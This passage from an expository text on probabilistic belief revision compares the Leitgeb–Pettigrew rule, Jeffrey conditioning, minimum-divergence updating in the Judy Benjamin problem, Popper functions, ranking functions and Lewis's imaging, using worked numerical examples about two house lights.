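| 00 (both off) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Sum of squared changes | | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| KL(B′, B) | | 0.226 | 0.237 |

The argument for the rule is that it minimises expected inaccuracy. Leitgeb and Pettigrew hold that an agent should adopt whichever posterior the prior expects to be most accurate, out of those that satisfy the constraint. They also argue that inaccuracy is quadratic, as the Brier score is. The prior's expectation of the Brier score of B′ is

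1 − Σ<sub>w</sub> B(w)² + Σ<sub>w</sub> (B′(w) − B(w))².

Only the last sum depends on the posterior, so the choice with the highest expected accuracy is also the nearest in squared distance. In the example, the expected score is 0.820 for the Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule and 0.825 for Jeffrey's.

Eva and Hartmann show that both rules have a desirable feature. Under each, raising the probability of a sentence never lowers the probability of anything it implies. But the Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule can reduce a world's probability to zero on modest evidence. If "not both on" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, each of its three worlds loses 0.1, so the probability of a dark house drops from 0.1 to zero although nothing has ruled it out.

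The rule also does not approach conditioning as the evidence becomes more certain. If the new probability of "not both on" is 0.999, the rule gives a dark house about 0.233, whereas conditioning gives it 0.167. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept this jump. They distinguish evidence that eliminates worlds from evidence that only changes their probabilities. When evidence eliminates worlds, the agent calculates expected inaccuracy over the remaining ones alone, which leads to conditioning.

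### A red car and a belief in ghosts

Levinstein's *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating* gives a more serious objection. Suppose you are 95% sure that the car behind a door is blue and 5% sure that it is red. You also think ghosts exist with probability 0.0005, independently of the car's color. The door opens and, in fairly good light, you become 99% sure that the car is red. The Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule adds about 0.47 to the probability of each of the two worlds where the car is red, one with ghosts and one without, so you become 47% sure that ghosts exist.

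Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability of ghosts at 0.0005. Conditioning would also leave it there if you had become certain that the car was red. The Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule fails because it divides the new probability among the worlds regardless of how probable they were before.

In another of Levinstein's cases, a voter thinks a president has a 43% chance of re-election, but only a 25% chance if unemployment rises. The voter's confidence that unemployment will rise then goes from 20% to 98%. The rule raises the chance of re-election to 44%, although the voter thought rising unemployment would make re-election less likely.

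A defender could add rigidity to the constraints, which would make the rule agree with Jeffrey's. Leitgeb and Pettigrew allow this. They say their theory cannot determine which constraints the evidence imposes, and that rigidity is sometimes inappropriate. Levinstein replies that the addition is ad hoc, because if accuracy is what matters, an agent should not give up expected accuracy to preserve old proportions.

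The strange preference arises even if one uses the Brier score only to compare beliefs at a single time, and not for updating. Before the door opens, the score leads you to expect someone who is 47% sure of ghosts to be more accurate than someone with the posterior from Jeffrey's rule. Levinstein concludes that one should reject quadratic scores altogether.

The logarithmic score avoids the problem. It measures inaccuracy as −ln B′(w), where w is the actual world. Its expected value under the prior B is the reversed divergence KL(B, B′) plus a term that does not depend on the posterior B′, so minimising expected inaccuracy gives Jeffrey's rule. The objection therefore applies to squared error, not to accuracy arguments in general.

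### Judy Benjamin

Distance measures that agree when a constraint fixes the probabilities of a partition can disagree when it fixes a conditional probability. Bas van Fraassen introduced the standard example in 1981, taking its main character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games in an area divided into Red and Blue territory. Each territory has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she considers all four quadrants equally likely. Her headquarters then radios that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. What probability should she now assign to being in Blue territory?

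Most people answer that her probability of being in Blue territory should still be 1/2, since the message concerned only what to expect if she is in Red territory. Her probabilities for Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and Blue would then change from 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2.

Minimising KL(B′, B) gives a different answer. Let r be the new probability of Red, so that Red Headquarters gets 3r/4 and Red Second Company gets r/4. The chain rule, applied to Red and Blue, gives

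KL(B′, B) = r ln(r / 0.5) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / 0.5) + r × K,

where K is the divergence inside Red, 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.131. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives ln(r / (1 − r)) = −K, so the odds of Red to Blue are e<sup>−0.131</sup>, or 0.877. Red gets 0.467 and Blue gets 0.533. Red Headquarters and Red Second Company get 0.351 and 0.117.

Blue gains probability because of the term r × K. The proportions within Red have changed, so any probability that stays there adds to the divergence, and moving a little of it to Blue lowers the total. The divergence is 0.0633 at this posterior and 0.0654 if Blue stays at 1/2.

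The same happens for any odds except 1 to 1, whichever Red area they favour.

| Message about Headquarters, if in Red | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| Odds of 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| Odds of 3 to 1 | 0.533 |
| Odds of 9 to 1 | 0.591 |
| Certain | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking, as if the risk of being at the enemy's headquarters had made her more confident that she was among friends. Grove and Halpern extend the objection by supposing she knows in advance that she will hear odds other than 1 to 1. Every such message would raise the probability of Blue, so it seems that she should raise it before hearing the message. Raising it only afterward violates Huttegger's averaging condition.

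### Defences of the higher answer

Van Fraassen credits Peter Williams with a reply. If headquarters had said that Judy was certain to be in the Headquarters Company area if she was in Red, this would seem to mean that she was not in Red Second Company. Conditioning on that gives Blue a probability of 2/3. A rule that keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2 for all other odds must then jump to 2/3 at certainty, whereas under minimum divergence the probability rises smoothly to 2/3. Van Fraassen took this to refute the popular answer.

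Others have defended minimum divergence on different grounds. According to Eva and colleagues, Vasudevan justifies it by assuming that the informant's report omits no relevant information. Lukits (2014) argues in *The principle of maximum entropy* that opponents misapply independence assumptions and that an intuitive approach to the case supports minimum divergence. *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* (2020) prefers van Fraassen's approach to leaving the probability of Blue fixed, but finds that his approach violates Reflection.

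Even if the probability of Blue should rise, how much it should rise is unclear. Van Fraassen and two colleagues pointed out in 1986 that other measures that agree with Jeffrey's rule give different answers. Eva and colleagues derive general formulas for four f-divergences. These formulas give the following results for Judy.

| Measure | f(x) | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed Kullback–Leibler | −ln x | 0.500 |
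| Hellinger | (1 − √x)² | 0.517 |
| Kullback–Leibler | x ln x | 0.533 |
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | 0.556 |

Minimizing the reversed divergence leaves the probability of Blue unchanged because this divergence weights the change inside Red by Red's old probability, 0.5. The term r × K becomes 0.5 times the reversed divergence inside Red, which does not depend on r, so moving probability to Blue no longer reduces it.

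With squared error, the answer depends on how finely Judy divides Blue territory into worlds. Blue gets a probability of 0.556 if she counts the two Blue areas as separate worlds, but 0.538 if she counts them as one. Each f-divergence gives the same answer either way.

### Conditioning on the message

Van Fraassen treats the message as a constraint, an instruction to Judy to make her conditional probability 3/4. Grove and Halpern question this and instead read the message as a true statement about what headquarters believes. Judy can condition on such a statement once her possible worlds include headquarters' beliefs.

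In their model, headquarters has some probability distribution over the four quadrants, and Judy doesn't know which. She starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities headquarters might give to three of the quadrants, which also determine the fourth. Headquarters always sends a message of the same form, reporting its actual probability for the Headquarters Company area given Red. Judy trusts headquarters, so her own probability for each quadrant is the average of the probabilities headquarters might give it.

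Under these assumptions, the probability that headquarters gives to Blue is independent of the conditional probability in its message. Learning that conditional probability therefore leaves Judy's probability for Blue at 1/2. This is true even if the message uses the word "certain", because Grove and Halpern take it to mean that the probability is within a tiny margin of 1. In his limiting case, van Fraassen assumed that such a message rules out Red Second Company completely, but on their reading it does not.

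They acknowledge that other assumptions might give other answers, and such assumptions are easy to find. Suppose headquarters also began with equal probabilities, and Judy knows how it arrived at odds of 3 to 1. It may have searched Red Second Company, with a two-thirds chance of finding her platoon if it was there, and found nobody. Conditioning on the failed search gives Blue a probability of 0.6. Or it may have received a report that was three times as likely if the platoon was in Red Headquarters as in any other quadrant. Conditioning on that report gives Blue 0.333. Headquarters could truthfully send the same message in both cases, so the right posterior depends on how it came to send the message, as in the Monty Hall puzzle.

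### Learning a conditional

Judy's message is a conditional, of the form "if A, then C", with a probability attached. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009) argues that Jeffrey's rule can handle it after all. The partition is Blue, Red Headquarters and Red Second Company. If Judy judges that the message is irrelevant to whether she is in Red, she keeps Red at 1/2 and divides it 3 to 1, so the new probabilities are 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. Jeffrey's rule then rescales the probabilities of the worlds in each cell to match these totals, keeping their ratios within the cell. Richard Bradley had already proposed this procedure under the name Adams conditioning. Minimising the reversed divergence gives the same result.

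Douven and Romeijn also reject the argument from certainty, using an example in which Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset. Sarah thinks they can sit inside if it rains. Marian then learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks. Suppose Sarah had given rain a probability of 0.3, and drinks a probability of 0.8 if it rained. Conditioning on "it will not both rain and be possible to have drinks" would lower her probability of rain to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08, even though the wedding booking gives her no reason to think rain is less likely.

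Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah has learned more than that sentence. She has also learned that something will stop them from sitting inside if it rains, and she considers this independent of the weather. Conditioning on both leaves the probability of rain at 0.3. They explain another example in the same way. Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit and then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. Harry becomes more confident that she passed, although conditioning on a conditional alone can never make its "if" part more probable. The increase comes from combining the conditional with seeing Sue buy the outfit. These replies are convincing, but they require the user to notice the additional evidence.

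Sometimes the "then" part should keep its probability instead. In another example from Douven and Romeijn, Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate becomes less confident that Henry robbed the jeweller and no more confident that he shot him.

For cases like this, Douven and Romeijn give each world a weight that represents how strongly the agent resists changing that world's probability, and they minimise a weighted Hellinger distance. In their example, A has probability 0.8, C has probability 0.2, and both are true with probability 0.1. The agent learns that if A is true, the odds of C are 3 to 1. With equal weights, C rises to about 0.68 and A falls to about 0.71. If the two worlds where C is true have 100 times the weight of the others, C stays at about 0.2 and A falls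 to about 0.13. Douven and Romeijn suggest that setting the weights may be an art.

Eva and colleagues find this too vague and defend a single measure for all cases, the reversed divergence. They require the measure to be an f-divergence, since f-divergences agree with Jeffrey's rule, and minimising it to minimise expected inaccuracy under some strictly proper score. Only the reversed divergence meets both conditions, and it does so with the logarithmic score. This is a good argument for someone who already accepts Jeffrey's rule, but it gives a supporter of the Brier score no independent reason to accept the rule.

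The proposal also has the jump that van Fraassen wanted to avoid. Judy keeps her probability for Blue at 1/2 when the odds are 999 to 1, but at certainty Eva and colleagues have her condition, which raises it to 2/3. They defend treating the two cases differently on the grounds that only certainty rules out a world.

A fixed measure still can't handle every conditional. Eva and colleagues describe a scientist, Lena, who learns that one of her hypotheses makes an experimental result much more probable than she had thought. This should make her more confident in the hypothesis if she already expected the result, and less confident if she expected it not to occur. If she had no view, her confidence should stay the same. Minimizing the reversed divergence alone never changes her confidence in the hypothesis.

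They add a constraint before minimising. The hypothesis must become more probable if the result's prior probability was above 1/2, and less probable if it was below 1/2. But if the constraint requires the probability to rise and sets no minimum increase, there is no nearest distribution. If the hypothesis started at 0.2, then 0.21 satisfies the constraint, but 0.201 is nearer, and 0.2001 is nearer still. So Lena has to decide how much the news supports the hypothesis before the rule can give her a posterior.

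## Evidence that had probability zero

A neighbour tells Ruth that the kitchen light is off. Ruth trusts the neighbour completely and conditions on this, so worlds 11 and 10 drop to zero, and 01 and 00 rise to 0.667 and 0.333. Then she walks past the house and sees the kitchen light on. Nobody has touched a switch, so the neighbour was wrong. Ruth would have to divide zero by zero to condition on "the kitchen light is on".

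Jeffrey's rule also divides by the cell's old probability, so it too fails when that probability is zero. If Ruth becomes only 90% sure that the kitchen light is on, the rule still gives her no way to divide the 0.9 between worlds 11 and 10. Pearl's rule multiplies the old probability by a likelihood, so a zero stays zero. Adams conditioning has the same problem, as *Imaginary Kinematics* (2018) points out, but imaging does not.

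### What the distribution leaves out

Tom hears the same report and sees the same light, but he started with different opinions.

| World | Ruth at first | Tom at first | Both after "kitchen off" | Ruth after seeing the light | Tom after seeing the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.857 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
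| 00 (both off) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

After the neighbour's report, Ruth and Tom have the same belief state. But before it, Ruth thought that if the kitchen light was on, the hall light probably was too, while Tom thought it probably wasn't. Once the report turns out to be false, each can reasonably return to that earlier opinion, as in the last two columns. No rule that uses only the current distribution and the new sentence can give both answers. For example, choosing the nearest distribution in squared distance gives 11 and 10 probability 0.5 each for both Ruth and Tom.

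Mathematicians sometimes use approximation to define probabilities conditional on evidence that had probability zero. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, discusses an example from Émile Borel. Someone picks a point on the earth's surface at random and reveals only that it is on the equator. The equator has probability zero, but one can condition on a thin band around it and let the width shrink, which gives a probability of 1/2 that the point is in the western hemisphere. This answer assumes a band of constant width. A band that stays thicker in the west as it shrinks gives a higher probability, so the answer depends on the choice of approximation as well as on the original distribution.

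Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, notes that evidence that had probability zero is critical in game theory, where a player may have to plan for a move that they were certain an opponent would not make. Such evidence can also arise in everyday situations, as it did when Ruth trusted a mistaken neighbour.

### Never letting a world reach zero

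The simplest remedy is to give every possible world a positive probability. Philosophers call this requirement regularity, and Makinson attributes it to Rudolf Carnap. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) considers a betting argument for it. An agent who gives a sentence probability zero should be willing to sell, for nothing, a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true. If the sentence is true in some possible world, the agent loses money there and gains nothing anywhere else. This argument is weaker than the usual betting arguments because the loss is possible but not certain.

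A regular agent can't condition on the neighbour's report, because that would reduce the probabilities of worlds 11 and 10 to zero. Makinson credits this point to William Harper. But Ruth could use Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability of "the kitchen light is off" from 0.3 to 0.99 instead of 1. Worlds 11 and 10 would then keep probabilities of 0.0057 and 0.0043. If seeing the light later makes her 99% sure that it is on, Jeffrey's rule raises them to 0.566 and 0.424, in the original ratio of 4 to 3. A regular agent therefore needs only a prior and the usual inputs to Jeffrey's rule, which always determines the next state, so Ruth can repeat the process as often as she likes.

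Under regularity, an agent can never be certain of anything except logical truths. Boutilier (1993), in *The Probability of a Possibility*, argues that accepting some things outright has practical advantages, because an agent can apply rules of logic to full beliefs without considering everything else it knows. This may be worth occasionally having to take a belief back. Makinson adds, following Wolfgang Spohn, that regularity avoids the problem instead of solving it, because it abolishes the distinction between the logically impossible and the totally improbable.

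A defender might say that regularity applies only to the worlds that learning leaves possible. Ruth could then condition on the neighbour's report and still be regular, but she would be no better prepared for seeing the light, because 11 and 10 would no longer be among her possibilities.

With infinitely many worlds, regularity can also require probabilities that are not real numbers. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number, no positive real number is small enough to be each ticket's probability of winning. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, instead use infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, argues that two mistakes underlie the popular view that degrees of belief need such numbers.

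### Popper functions

Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. A Popper function Π gives a number Π(A | E) for every sentence A and every consistent sentence E. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *On Probabilistic Representation of Nonprobabilistic Belief Revision*, impose four conditions:

1. Π(E | E) = 1.
2. For each fixed E, the numbers Π(A | E) obey the axioms of probability.
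3. If E and F are logically equivalent, Π(A | E) = Π(A | F).
4. Π(A and C | E) = Π(A | E) × Π(C | A and E), if A and E are consistent with each other.

The agent's current belief state is B(A) = Π(A | T), where T is a logical truth. With T in place of E, the fourth condition becomes

B(A and C) = B(A) × Π(C | A).

If B(A) is positive, dividing the equation by B(A) gives the usual formula for conditional probability. If B(A) is zero, B(A and C) is also zero, so the equation holds for any value of Π(C | A), and the user has to supply that value. In the example, Π(11 | kitchen on) is 4/7 for Ruth and 1/7 for Tom.

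Some versions of the theory don't guarantee a useful answer. Makinson shows that Popper's own axioms leave open what happens when a consistent sentence has probability zero. A system that Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum published in 1940 requires a genuine probability distribution in every such case, as the four conditions above do. Another convention gives every sentence probability 1 conditional on such evidence, so Ruth would be certain both that the hall light is on and that it is off.

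A Popper function determines the next distribution but not the next Popper function. Suppose Ruth realizes that she was looking at the wrong house, and then learns that the kitchen light is off. She cannot use Π( · | kitchen on and kitchen off), because no world makes both true. Lindström and Rabinowicz note that a single Popper function therefore doesn't allow repeated revision. Assigning a Popper function to every distribution in advance avoids this problem, but the agent's response to a surprise then depends only on its current distribution, not on how it arrived there.

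### Ordered lists of distributions

Another approach is to keep several distributions in order. The first is the agent's current belief state, and the others are fallbacks. On learning A, the agent finds the first distribution on the list that gives A a positive probability, and conditions that distribution on A. After the neighbour's report, Ruth's list is:

1. 01 has probability 2/3 and 00 has 1/3.
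2. 11 has probability 4/7 and 10 has 3/7.

Tom's list has the same first entry, but its second gives 1/7 to world 11 and 6/7 to world 10. Halpern suggests thinking of each distribution as belonging to a hypothesis about how the world works. The agent uses the first hypothesis until an observation rules it out, then moves to the next.

Boutilier builds such lists by ranking worlds by plausibility and giving each world a weight, which matters only relative to the weights of other worlds of the same rank. He proves that the resulting rule agrees with conditioning whenever the evidence has positive probability, and that revisions of the belief set, which contains the sentences with probability 1, satisfy the AGM postulates.

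When there are finitely many worlds, lists and Popper functions contain the same information if no world has positive probability in two distributions on the list. To turn a Popper function into a list, Halpern starts with the smallest set of worlds that has probability 1. He then takes the smallest set that has probability 1 given that the actual world lies outside the first set, and so on. For Ruth, this gives {01, 00} and then {11, 10}. Infinitesimals are a third way to express the same thing. If Ruth gives "kitchen on" an infinitesimal probability ε, divided 4 to 3 between 11 and 10, then ε cancels when she conditions on seeing the light.

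The match between Popper functions and lists of distributions can fail when there are infinitely many worlds. Halpern, crediting Robert Stalnaker, gives the example of a Popper function on the natural numbers that makes all the numbers in any finite set equally likely. A corresponding list would need a distribution that gave every natural number the same positive probability, and no such distribution exists.

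To revise repeatedly, the agent also needs a rule for changing the list. Under the standard definition of conditioning a list, due to Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, the agent conditions every distribution that gives A positive probability and deletes the others. When Ruth sees the kitchen light, she keeps only the distribution over 11 and 10, so she again has no distribution she can condition if she learns that the light is off.

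The alternative is to reorder the worlds without deleting any. Natural revision, which Boutilier suggests extending to probabilities, moves the most plausible A-worlds to the front and leaves the rest in order. Lexicographic revision moves all the A-worlds ahead of the others and keeps the order within each group. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that these two conditions determine the new order uniquely. According to *Iterated belief revision* (2025), the two methods give the same result if all the A-worlds were equally plausible beforehand. Otherwise they may differ.

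Suppose Ruth starts with all four worlds on one level and hears that the kitchen light is off, then that the hall light is on, and finally that the two lights match. These reports cannot all be true.

| After hearing | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen off | {01, 00}, then {11, 10} | {01, 00}, then {11, 10} |
| Hall on | 01, then 00, then {11, 10} | 01, then 11, then 00, then 10 |
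| The lights match | 00 comes first | 11 comes first |

Natural revision makes Ruth certain that both lights are off, so she gives up the report about the hall. Lexicographic revision makes her certain that both are on, so she gives up the older report about the kitchen. Neither choice is right in general, because which report she gives up should depend on which is less reliable, and neither method takes reliability into account. But both methods determine the whole new list. They may split a group of equally plausible worlds but never merge two groups, so the old weights are enough.

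### Grading disbelief by whole numbers

Spohn's ranking functions, which Kern-Isberner and Spohn (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics*, use alongside probabilities, give each world w a rank κ(w). A rank is zero, a positive whole number or infinity, and at least one world must have rank 0. A higher rank means stronger disbelief. The rank of a sentence A is the lowest rank of any A-world, and the agent believes A if "not A" has a rank above zero. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

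κ(C | A) = κ(A and C) − κ(A).

One can think of a rank as an order of magnitude of probability, so a world of rank n has a probability of about ε<sup>n</sup> for some tiny ε. Dividing powers of ε subtracts their exponents. The largest term dominates a sum of such powers, so A has the same rank as its least disbelieved world.

The counterpart of Jeffrey's rule starts with a new rank n<sub>i</sub> for each cell E<sub>i</sub> of a partition, at least one of which must be 0. The new rank of a world w in cell E<sub>i</sub> is

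κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(E<sub>i</sub>) + n<sub>i</sub>.

All the ranks in a cell shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same, just as Jeffrey's rule preserves the proportions between probabilities within a cell. Suppose Ruth starts with the ranks in the first column below. She then learns that the kitchen light is on, and gives "kitchen off" rank 3. Later she learns that the light is off, and gives "kitchen on" rank 2.

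| World | Initial rank | After "kitchen on" | After "kitchen off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 00 (both off) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Ruth changes her mind twice and returns to exactly the state of belief she started with. The user has to supply the initial ranks and, for each piece of evidence, a number for how firmly to accept it. These determine all the new ranks, so revision can continue indefinitely unless a cell gets rank infinity, which permanently rules out its worlds. Spohn (2009) argues that an agent's ranks can be measured from how its beliefs change.

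Ranks are too coarse to replace probabilities, since they can't express that one world is 4/3 times as likely as another. An agent could combine the two by keeping a distribution over the worlds of each rank, but Boutilier points out that revision can give the same rank to worlds that had different ranks before, and then nothing determines their relative probability. This would have happened to worlds 11 and 00 if Ruth had given "kitchen off" rank 1 instead of 3, because both would have ended up with rank 2. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Belief States* (Boutilier 1995) describes two ways to turn a Popper function into a new one. The first extends Spohn's ranks with probabilities, and the second uses only the structure of the original function.

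### When agents share only their certainties

A belief set determines even less about how it should be revised than a probability distribution does. Peter Gärdenfors suggested deriving the revision of belief sets from the revision of probabilities. One takes a distribution that gives probability 1 to exactly the sentences in the belief set and revises it. The sentences that then have probability 1 form the revised belief set. But distributions that give probability 1 to the same sentences may lead to different revised belief sets. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this the non-uniqueness problem.

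They give the example of Castor and Pollux, who are certain of the same things, including two independent sentences x and y, and have the same policy for revising their beliefs. Castor thinks r, which supports x, is very likely, and s, which supports y, is not. Pollux thinks the reverse. When both learn that x and y are not both true, Castor may reasonably keep x while Pollux keeps y.

One could require agents who start with the same certainties to have the same certainties after any revision. Lindström and Rabinowicz prove that this requirement is consistent by imagining that, after a surprise, every agent uses the same ordered list of distributions, whatever they believed before. But the requirement forces Castor and Pollux to agree, which seems wrong. A more cautious proposal keeps only the sentences that all the revised distributions make certain, but the resulting belief set may not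 belong to any actual agent. One can also choose a single distribution to represent each belief set, but that choice is arbitrary, and a bad one can give the wrong belief set when the agent revises more than once.

Lindström and Rabinowicz prefer either of two approaches, or a combination of them. The first allows several possible outcomes. The second treats an agent's state of mind as determining both a belief set and a distribution, though it may contain more than either. Allowing several outcomes makes repeated revision harder to describe, because one distribution might lead from belief set K to belief set L, and another from L to M, even though no single agent could go from K to M by those two steps. The second approach seems better suited to Ruth and Tom, who have the same distribution after the neighbour's report but differ in what they would believe if the report proved false.

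### Imaging as conditioning on a stronger sentence

Popper functions can also represent rules that seem quite unlike conditioning. Cross (2000) proves in *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* that imaging on a sentence A can always be described as conditioning a Popper function on some sentence that entails A.

In the original example with two lights, conditioning on a stronger sentence can reproduce the result of imaging. Imaging on "the lights are not both on" gives worlds 10, 01 and 00 probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Conditioning on a sentence about the lights alone can't produce these probabilities, because it would preserve the ratio of 3 to 2 between 10 and 01. But suppose the language also describes a signal that arrives with probability 5/6 in world 10, 1 in world 01 and 1/2 in world 00. The sentence "the lights are not both on and the signal arrived" has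 probability 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.5, and conditioning on it gives the same probabilities as imaging. Ordinary conditioning is enough here because every world had a positive prior probability. When imaging moves probability to worlds that had none, ordinary conditioning cannot reproduce the result, but a Popper function can.

Cross accepts earlier results by Lewis and Gärdenfors that imaging on A agrees with conditioning on A only in trivial cases, and the theorem does not change this. The stronger sentence may just be a device for reproducing the answer, like the added event in Diaconis and Zabell's theorem, so Cross's theorem does not show that an agent who images has learned that sentence. Cross's result also extends to any method of revision that meets certain minimal requirements, so it is not a reason to prefer imaging to those other methods.

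## Imaging: moving probability to the most similar worlds

Imaging began as part of a theory of the word "if". Philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to know how confident a speaker should be in a conditional such as "if the kitchen light is on, the hall light is on". The natural answer was the conditional probability of the "then" part given the "if" part, which is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.571, in the house with two lights. In 1976 David Lewis proved that no conditional sentence can always have this probability. In the same paper he introduced imaging, which gives the probability of one kind of conditional.

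### Conditionals and conditional probability

Lewis's proof assumes that a conditional A → C is true or false in each world, like any other sentence, and that its probability equals B(C | A) in every belief state. That includes the belief states an agent would reach by conditioning on C or on "not C". In the first of these the agent is certain of C, so the conditional has probability 1. In the other the agent is certain that C is false, so the conditional has probability 0. By the law of total probability,

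B(A → C) = 1 × B(C) + 0 × B(not C) = B(C).

So B(C | A) would have to equal B(C) whenever A leaves both C and "not C" possible. In the example, 0.571 would have to equal 0.6. Philosophers call this a triviality result because the assumption could hold only for agents who never treat one sentence as evidence about another unless the first settles whether the second is true.

Lewis had earlier thought that the equation could work. Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, discusses a textbook that Lewis started and abandoned, in which a conditional presupposes that its "if" part is true. Lewis assigns the conditional a number using a special measure that first conditions on this presupposition. The conditional about the lights then gets the desired 0.571. Schwarz argues that the 1976 proof does not refute this proposal, because the special measure violates the laws of probability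 that the proof uses. But for the same reason, the number is not a probability in the usual sense. Lewis also never worked out what compound sentences presuppose.

### Lewis's rule

Robert Stalnaker had proposed a different account of conditionals. On his account, "if A were true, C would be true" is true in a world w if C is true in the A-world most similar to w. Suppose that every world has exactly one nearest A-world, and that an A-world is nearest to itself. To image on A, the agent moves the whole probability of each world where A is false to its nearest A-world. If B<sup>A</sup> is the resulting belief state, then for each A-world w

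B<sup>A</sup>(w) = B(w) + the sum of B(w′) over all worlds w′ where A is false and whose nearest A-world is w,

and B<sup>A</sup>(w) = 0 for every other world.

Let A be "the kitchen light is on", and measure similarity by Hamming distance. The nearest A-world to 01 is 11, and the nearest to 00 is 10. Imaging on A therefore raises the probability of 11 from 0.4 to 0.6 and that of 10 from 0.3 to 0.4, so the hall light is on with probability 0.6.

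This is also the agent's prior probability for Stalnaker's conditional "if the kitchen light were on, the hall light would be on", which is true in worlds 11 and 01. A world w′ contributes its probability to B<sup>A</sup>(C) exactly when its nearest A-world is a C-world, which is also when the conditional is true at w′. So for every A and C, the image of B on A gives C the same probability that B gives the conditional. In this example, that equals the prior probability that the hall light is on, but it depends on the similarity relation. If the kitchen switch also turned on the hall light, 11 would be the nearest world to 00 where the kitchen light is on, and the conditional would have probability 0.7.

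Probabilities of this kind can be very different from conditional probabilities. Schwarz's *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* gives the example of a government that rescued the banks in a financial crisis. Suppose the government did not in fact rescue them, and only made everyone believe it had. The banks evidently survived anyway, so the conditional probability of bankruptcies given no rescue is low. Yet it is very plausible that some banks would have failed if the government had not rescued them.

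Lewis illustrated the rule with three worlds that each have probability 1/3. Sentence A is true in w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, and w<sub>2</sub> is the A-world nearest to w<sub>3</sub>.

| World | Prior | Conditioning on A | Imaging on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| w<sub>1</sub> | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| w<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| w<sub>3</sub> | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning and imaging each make a minimal revision, but in different senses. Conditioning keeps w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> equally likely. In general, it preserves the "probability ratios, equalities and inequalities" among sentences that imply A, as Lewis wrote in a passage that Eva and Hartmann quote. But in effect it moves half of w<sub>3</sub>'s probability to w<sub>1</sub>, even though w<sub>2</sub> is more like w<sub>3</sub>. Imaging avoids what Lewis called "gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar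 worlds", but it makes w<sub>2</sub> twice as likely as w<sub>1</sub>.

Before Ruth is surprised to see the kitchen light on, she gives probability 0.667 to world 01 and 0.333 to world 00. Imaging moves these probabilities to worlds 11 and 10 respectively. But Tom has the same belief state at that point, so he gets the same answer. The similarity relation determines the result, in place of the opinions they held before the report.

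### Sharing a world's probability

Learning that the lights are not both on creates a problem for Lewis's original rule, because 10 and 01 are equally near to 11. Gärdenfors (1982), in *Imaging and conditionalization*, and Lewis himself in 1981 generalized imaging to cover such cases. General imaging uses a transfer function T. For each sentence A, T<sub>A</sub>(w′, w) is the fraction of w′'s probability that goes to w, and

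B<sup>A</sup>(w) = Σ<sub>w′</sub> B(w′) × T<sub>A</sub>(w′, w).

The fractions for each w′ add up to 1, so the total probability stays the same. Usually they are positive only for A-worlds, which makes the agent certain of A, and each A-world keeps all its own probability. Lewis's original rule is the case where, for each w′, one fraction is 1 and the rest are 0.

The simplest way to deal with ties is to split a world's probability equally among its nearest A-worlds, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the running example. The philosopher James Joyce calls this version Laplacian imaging. If every A-world counted as nearest, Laplacian imaging would agree with the Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule for evidence learned with certainty.

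When worlds tie for nearest, the probability of a conditional can also differ from the probability that imaging gives its consequent. Suppose "if A, then C" is true in a world only if C holds in all the nearest A-worlds. "If the lights were not both on, the kitchen light would be on" is then true only in 10, and has probability 0.3. "If the lights were not both on, the kitchen light would be off" is true in 01 and 00, and also has probability 0.3. Neither conditional is true in 11, but imaging moves half of that world's 0.4 to 10, so "the kitchen light is on" gets a probability of 0.5. Schwarz shows that the image of C on A can exceed the probability of the conditional but can never fall below it.

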